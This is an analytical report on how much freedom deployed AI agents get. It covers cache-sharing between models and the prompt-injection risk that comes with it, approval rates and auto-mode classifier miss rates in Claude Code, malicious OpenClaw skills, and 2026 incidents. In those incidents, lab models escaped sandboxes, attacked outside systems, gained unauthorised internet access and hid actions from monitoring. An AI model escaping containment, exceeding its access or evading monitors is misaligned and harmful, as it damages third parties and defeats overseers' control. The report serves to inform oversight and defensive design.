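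In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) connected pairs of different models by training a small neural network, the fuser, to translate one model's cache into a form the other can use and merge the two caches. The receiving model answers from the merged cache. They argue that text is slow and ambiguous, and that rigid message templates are not enough for flexible collaboration on open-ended subjects.

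The receiver in the main tests was a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters. Across four sets of multiple-choice questions, it scored an average of 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher with caches than with text, depending on the model it was paired with. In one timed comparison, an exchange took 1.6 seconds with text but only 0.45 seconds with caches, mostly because the first model no longer had to write anything.

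Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from training the fuser, since the models that exchanged text had no comparable training. Fu and colleagues also paired the receiver with a copy of itself, which had no new knowledge to add. That pair averaged 46.4% across the four tests, while a pair of different models averaged 48.0% with caches and 42.6% with text. Most of the advantage over text therefore remained when the second model added no knowledge.

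*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents LatentMAS, a system that needs no training and lets each agent reason without writing words. At every step, the system applies a simple conversion to the model's final list of numbers and feeds the result back in as the next input. After up to 80 steps, it places the agent's whole cache in front of the next agent's, and only the last agent writes text. Zou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, one step can hold as much information as several hundred tokens of text, and they put the figure at 471 for Qwen3-14B, the largest model they tested.

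LatentMAS's reported accuracy is up to 14.6% higher than a single model's, but its gains over the same team of agents exchanging text are smaller. They averaged 2.8% when the agents worked in sequence and 4.6% when several specialists reported to a summariser. Across 24 sequential comparisons on Qwen3 models, accuracy rose in 18, stayed the same in 2 and fell in 4, with an average gain of about 1.5 percentage points. A channel with hundreds of times the capacity of text made the answers only slightly better, which suggests that the loss of information Zhou and colleagues attribute to natural language matters little for such tasks.

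The savings in time and tokens are much larger. LatentMAS was about four times as fast as the teams that exchanged text, and produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens. But teams that exchange text can be much slower than a single model. On one set of science questions, Qwen3-14B took 338 seconds alone (92.6% accuracy), 5,125 seconds as a team exchanging text (95.9%) and 1,136 seconds with LatentMAS (95.6%).

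All these results come from small open models answering questions or writing short programs. Fu and colleagues leave longer agent tasks with tools to future work. Research on the method continues, and *LatCom* (2026) compresses what the agents exchange, using LatentMAS as a baseline. A fourfold increase in speed could be enough to make a company that pays for millions of exchanges switch. Its customers might never know, because the agents' final answers would still be in words.

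A program can check the size of a cache, but nobody can list which of its values are acceptable. Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" that turns those values into readable text. This may help people find errors, but the text may leave out something that will influence the next agent.

Exchanging caches would also defeat the two-model split. In LatentMAS, the cache contains the first agent's input as well as its reasoning, and Zou and colleagues consider this complete transfer an advantage. If the quarantined model passed its cache to the privileged model, the privileged model would in effect have read Dana's email, including any instructions hidden in it. A program could still check the resulting tool calls, because the tools accept only requests in a defined format.

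## What builders have deployed

If competition pushes builders towards unrestricted agents, the agents in use should have fewer limits each year, and builders who keep their limits should be losing customers. The available evidence on this is only indirect. Surveys record what builders say about their own agents. Usage logs record what people do, but only in one company's product. Product documents list the default settings, which users may change. A single event such as a break-in can show how a company responds to harm, but not how common the harm is.

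### What builders say they run

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 20 teams' agents and 86 agents from the survey, all in production or pilot use.

Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most 10, and 47% said fewer than five. A short run can still be open-ended, as many of AgentDyn's tasks are, but in 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks beforehand. For example, one agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each part but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent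 explore freely, in a sandbox with automated tests of the results.

Teams also limited what their agents could access or change. One agent investigates faults in live computer systems but can only read data and write reports for engineers. Another has the same access rights as the employee using it. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up some capability in exchange for control.

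This suggests that builders have not yet abandoned limits. But the interviewed teams put correct results ahead of security, and restricted their agents mainly because models make mistakes, rather than to stop attackers. They may loosen the restrictions as models improve. Pan and colleagues think human oversight could last as a deliberate design choice, but their data can't show whether it will.

Branwen expected human checks to become a bottleneck, but so far they seem to be only a minor problem for these builders. Of 53 respondents, 66% could accept response times of minutes or longer, and interviewed teams said that agents this slow still did the work about ten times as fast as people. The pressure to work faster could grow once a company's rivals also use agents, because being ten times as fast as people would not make the company faster than those rivals.

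The sample is also not random. Pan and colleagues found participants through their professional networks and at AI events, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Companies willing to describe their agents to researchers may be more careful than other companies. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

The 2026 surveys that touch on the subject are much smaller. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) covers eleven teams in one software organisation, where 32 of 33 respondents said their agent could edit files, run commands or open changes for review. A different questionnaire asked ten people how much control humans kept. One said the agent acted unsupervised, three said it needed approval, and two said it didn't execute anything. The other four weren't sure, which suggests that surveying users is a poor way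 to find out what controls their agents have.

### What users approve

Usage logs avoid that problem. The most detailed ones come from Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic is measuring its own product, and outsiders can't check the logs.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent used to ask for approval by default before every file write and terminal command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used the product fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

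Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. In a sample of interruptions, 32% were to supply missing context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the logs don't record whether anyone was watching, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

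Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. Claude classified the calls using only what was visible in each one, so it may have missed a person who checked the work later.

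People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Agents therefore get less supervision on the longer tasks that most need flexibility.

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they evidently do read some requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

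A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than a programmer at work, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

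Even if real programmers are several times as careful, they would miss many dangerous commands. An ordinary agent that asks for approval of everything is therefore less safe than Kolluri and colleagues assumed when they measured approval load. This means designs that ask less often give up less protection than one would infer from their approval counts.

Users could also write rules that approve certain commands automatically. By June 2026, almost half of the command-line version's active users had done so. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node script to run, which in practice allows nearly everything. Bechard and colleagues had pointed out the same weakness in lists of permitted commands that include curl.

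Users could also have a program enforce limits on the agent, through Claude Code's built-in sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Anthropic hasn't said in these documents how many people use it, and some who skipped the prompts may have run the agent in a container of their own. Still, configuring a sandbox takes effort that utility benchmarks don't measure.

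### A model in place of the user

Anthropic's auto mode replaces manual approvals with a classifier model that checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. When a call is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. Manual approvals return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August, and Anthropic said in October that it would extend this to most Claude apps.

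The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. Willison accepts that this is better than constantly asking people, but points out that it still lets through 11%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Its miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

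Tests of prompt injection give only limited evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three current Claude models with auto mode on, and no attack succeeded. But with auto mode off and no other safeguards, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model, whereas an attacker could optimise against a current one.

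The same test provides more information about a similar feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review, which is done by a model. The review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version, which might do better.

Anthropic reports that auto mode users on team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes than other users. People who turn it on may be more active anyway. But if auto mode causes even part of the difference, builders have a good reason to stop their agents from repeatedly asking for approval, as the payoff model of competition predicts. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

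Auto mode restricts an agent more than skipping every prompt does, but an ordinary program can't determine what the classifier will allow. Users' fixed permission rules still apply before the classifier, except those broad enough to allow any code, which auto mode sets aside. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, but it must first recognise that an action would do this.

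### Constrained designs in products

Anthropic's rules for sharing data resemble information-flow control. The classifier's instructions distinguish secrets from other confidential information and state where each may go. Before an agent uploads code, auto mode also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Auto mode relies on a model to identify confidential data, whereas FIDES would compare labels attached to the data. The model may be right most of the time, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

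Developers can get real labels from FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework, but that doesn't show how many use them. Wang and colleagues' review of agent products looked for labels that users could set, so it could have missed any that developers attach out of users' view. We still don't know how widely companies use information-flow control or typed handoffs in production.

Fixed workflows are the best-documented constrained design, thanks to Pan and colleagues' interviews. CaMeL, which scored zero on AgentDyn, plans each request afresh. But a developer who maintains one workflow for thousands of similar requests can add a missing step, such as fetching a one-time password, after the first failure. CaMeL's score is therefore a poor guide to how much a company with similar requests loses by using a fixed workflow.

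Some builders vary the limits by action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an assistant for scientific computing that may read data and edit files in the user's workflow folders without asking. It needs approval before it writes anywhere else and each time it submits a workflow. Its developers would let it perform another class of actions alone, such as resubmitting a job after a repair, only once they had evidence that it did so reliably. This is a research system and may not be typical, but it shows how a builder can require approval only for the actions that matter most.

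### OpenClaw

The most prominent open-ended agent of 2026 came from a single developer, Peter Steinberger. He released it in November 2025 as a free, open-source program called Clawdbot and renamed it OpenClaw in January 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, it runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Users extend it with "skills", folders of written instructions and scripts that can let it read and write files, use web services and automate work in other programs.

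OpenClaw spread quickly. Adversa AI, a security company, says over 100,000 developers gave it passwords or other credentials within weeks. ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw Security Crisis Deepens* (2026) reports 368,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, and 12 million downloads by May. ClawSpiral is a weak source, and these counts measure interest better than regular use.

Security failures followed just as quickly. OpenClaw originally accepted connections from any network by default, so a careless installation left the agent open to the internet. According to Adversa AI, the search company Censys saw publicly exposed copies rise from roughly 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes another flaw, which let an attacker take complete control of a user's OpenClaw once the user clicked a malicious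 link.

ClawHub, the marketplace for skills, let anyone with a week-old GitHub account publish one. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, reported that Koi Security had found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. Immersive Labs (2026) reports that Koi's total later rose to at least 824 as the marketplace grew from about 2,800 skills to more than 10,700, and that Antiy, another security group, counted 1,184. By Koi's numbers, the malicious share fell from about 12% to 8%. ClawSpiral's figure of about 20% for that share doesn't fit a marketplace of that size.

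Narrowing what OpenClaw may do would not have prevented all of this. An exposed connection or a malicious link can compromise any program, although the damage is greater if the program can read someone's email and run commands. The malicious skills are a more direct result of open-endedness. Skills are so useful because they can contain any instruction or script, but this also means no program can fully check them.

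ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities*, on what appears to be an unofficial site, says that OpenClaw's recommended default now accepts connections only from the same computer. This change, the best-documented one to OpenClaw itself, blocks strangers on the network but doesn't restrict the agent's actions. OpenClaw's security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, told Infosecurity Magazine that "by no means" would he give such an agent unfettered access to his business.

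Organisations imposed stricter limits from outside. In a February article partly reposted by SoylentNews, Ars Technica reported that Meta and other AI companies were restricting OpenClaw's use. Jason Grad, who runs the internet company Massive, told his 20 employees to keep it off company hardware before any of them had installed it. In March, Chinese authorities warned banks and government agencies not to install it on office computers, according to the Bulgarian news report *Пекин предупреждава банки и агенции да не използват OpenClaw AI* (Banker.bg, 2026).

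Businesses kept building on OpenClaw despite these warnings. Tencent and JD.com were developing applications with it, and some Chinese local governments offered subsidies to companies that used it. OpenAI hired Steinberger and said it would keep OpenClaw open source. Massive tested OpenClaw on isolated machines, then released a product that lets other people's OpenClaw agents browse the web through its services. It still barred unprotected copies of OpenClaw from its own systems. Massive could earn money from the agents' flexibility while the agents' owners bore most of the risk.

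### Network access after the summer of 2026

AI companies' own research agents caused harm too. In July, OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown vulnerability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one.

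By 18 August, some had resumed and a significant number hadn't. OpenAI now required stronger isolation for code written by models and more controls between riskier workloads and the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts said the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

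Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and that an outside partner had left internet access open by mistake.

Anthropic paused these evaluations and resumed them under new rules. By default, tests of hacking ability now run without internet access, with the model as their only outside connection. Evaluators must verify this before each evaluation and monitor the model as it works. Anthropic also restarted most of its reinforcement learning after a pause of several weeks, but kept some high-risk training environments closed.

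The restriction makes some tests less realistic. OpenAI explains that the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on in tests of OpenAI's models so that agents could find their own tools and work more like real attackers. Anthropic's rules allow exceptions for tests that need the internet, depending on whether someone can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

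The limits became stricter over the following months. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but barred internet access during it.

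OpenAI had first set teams of agents to attack its research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws that OpenAI then fixed. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rule against internet access is easy to state in code, but it protects outsiders only if the software enforcing it has no such flaws. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether OpenAI will keep the rule once the incidents are no longer in the news.

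These measures apply to training and testing inside the companies and at their partners. Anthropic says its rules for evaluators don't cover customers who use models with safeguards. In the same month it cut off internet access in hacking tests, it stopped asking many Claude Code users to approve each action.

### Whether the limits follow the stakes

How much freedom an agent gets seems to depend on the stakes, and the evidence for a general move to open designs is weaker. Builders fixed the workflow for an agent that prepares insurance requests, and gave read-only access to an agent that investigates live systems. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. China restricted OpenClaw in banks and government offices while some of its local governments were paying companies to use it.

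But people mostly set limits based on what they themselves could lose, even though others sometimes have more at stake. Massive protected its own systems from agents it was willing to serve elsewhere. The laboratories cut network access after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Coding agents have drifted away from requiring human approval. In Claude Code, users started the shift by switching off the approval prompts or writing rules that allowed almost everything. Anthropic then changed the default to a classifier check that users would tolerate. This differs from the usual story about competition, in which builders remove limits to attract customers. Outsiders can test the new check only by sampling what the classifier does.

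Repeating Pan and colleagues' survey with the same teams would be a much better test of whether builders are loosening limits over time. The survey data end in November 2025, just as OpenClaw appeared and before auto mode existed. If the same products now take many more steps before a person intervenes, builders are loosening limits even where they once thought the stakes justified them.
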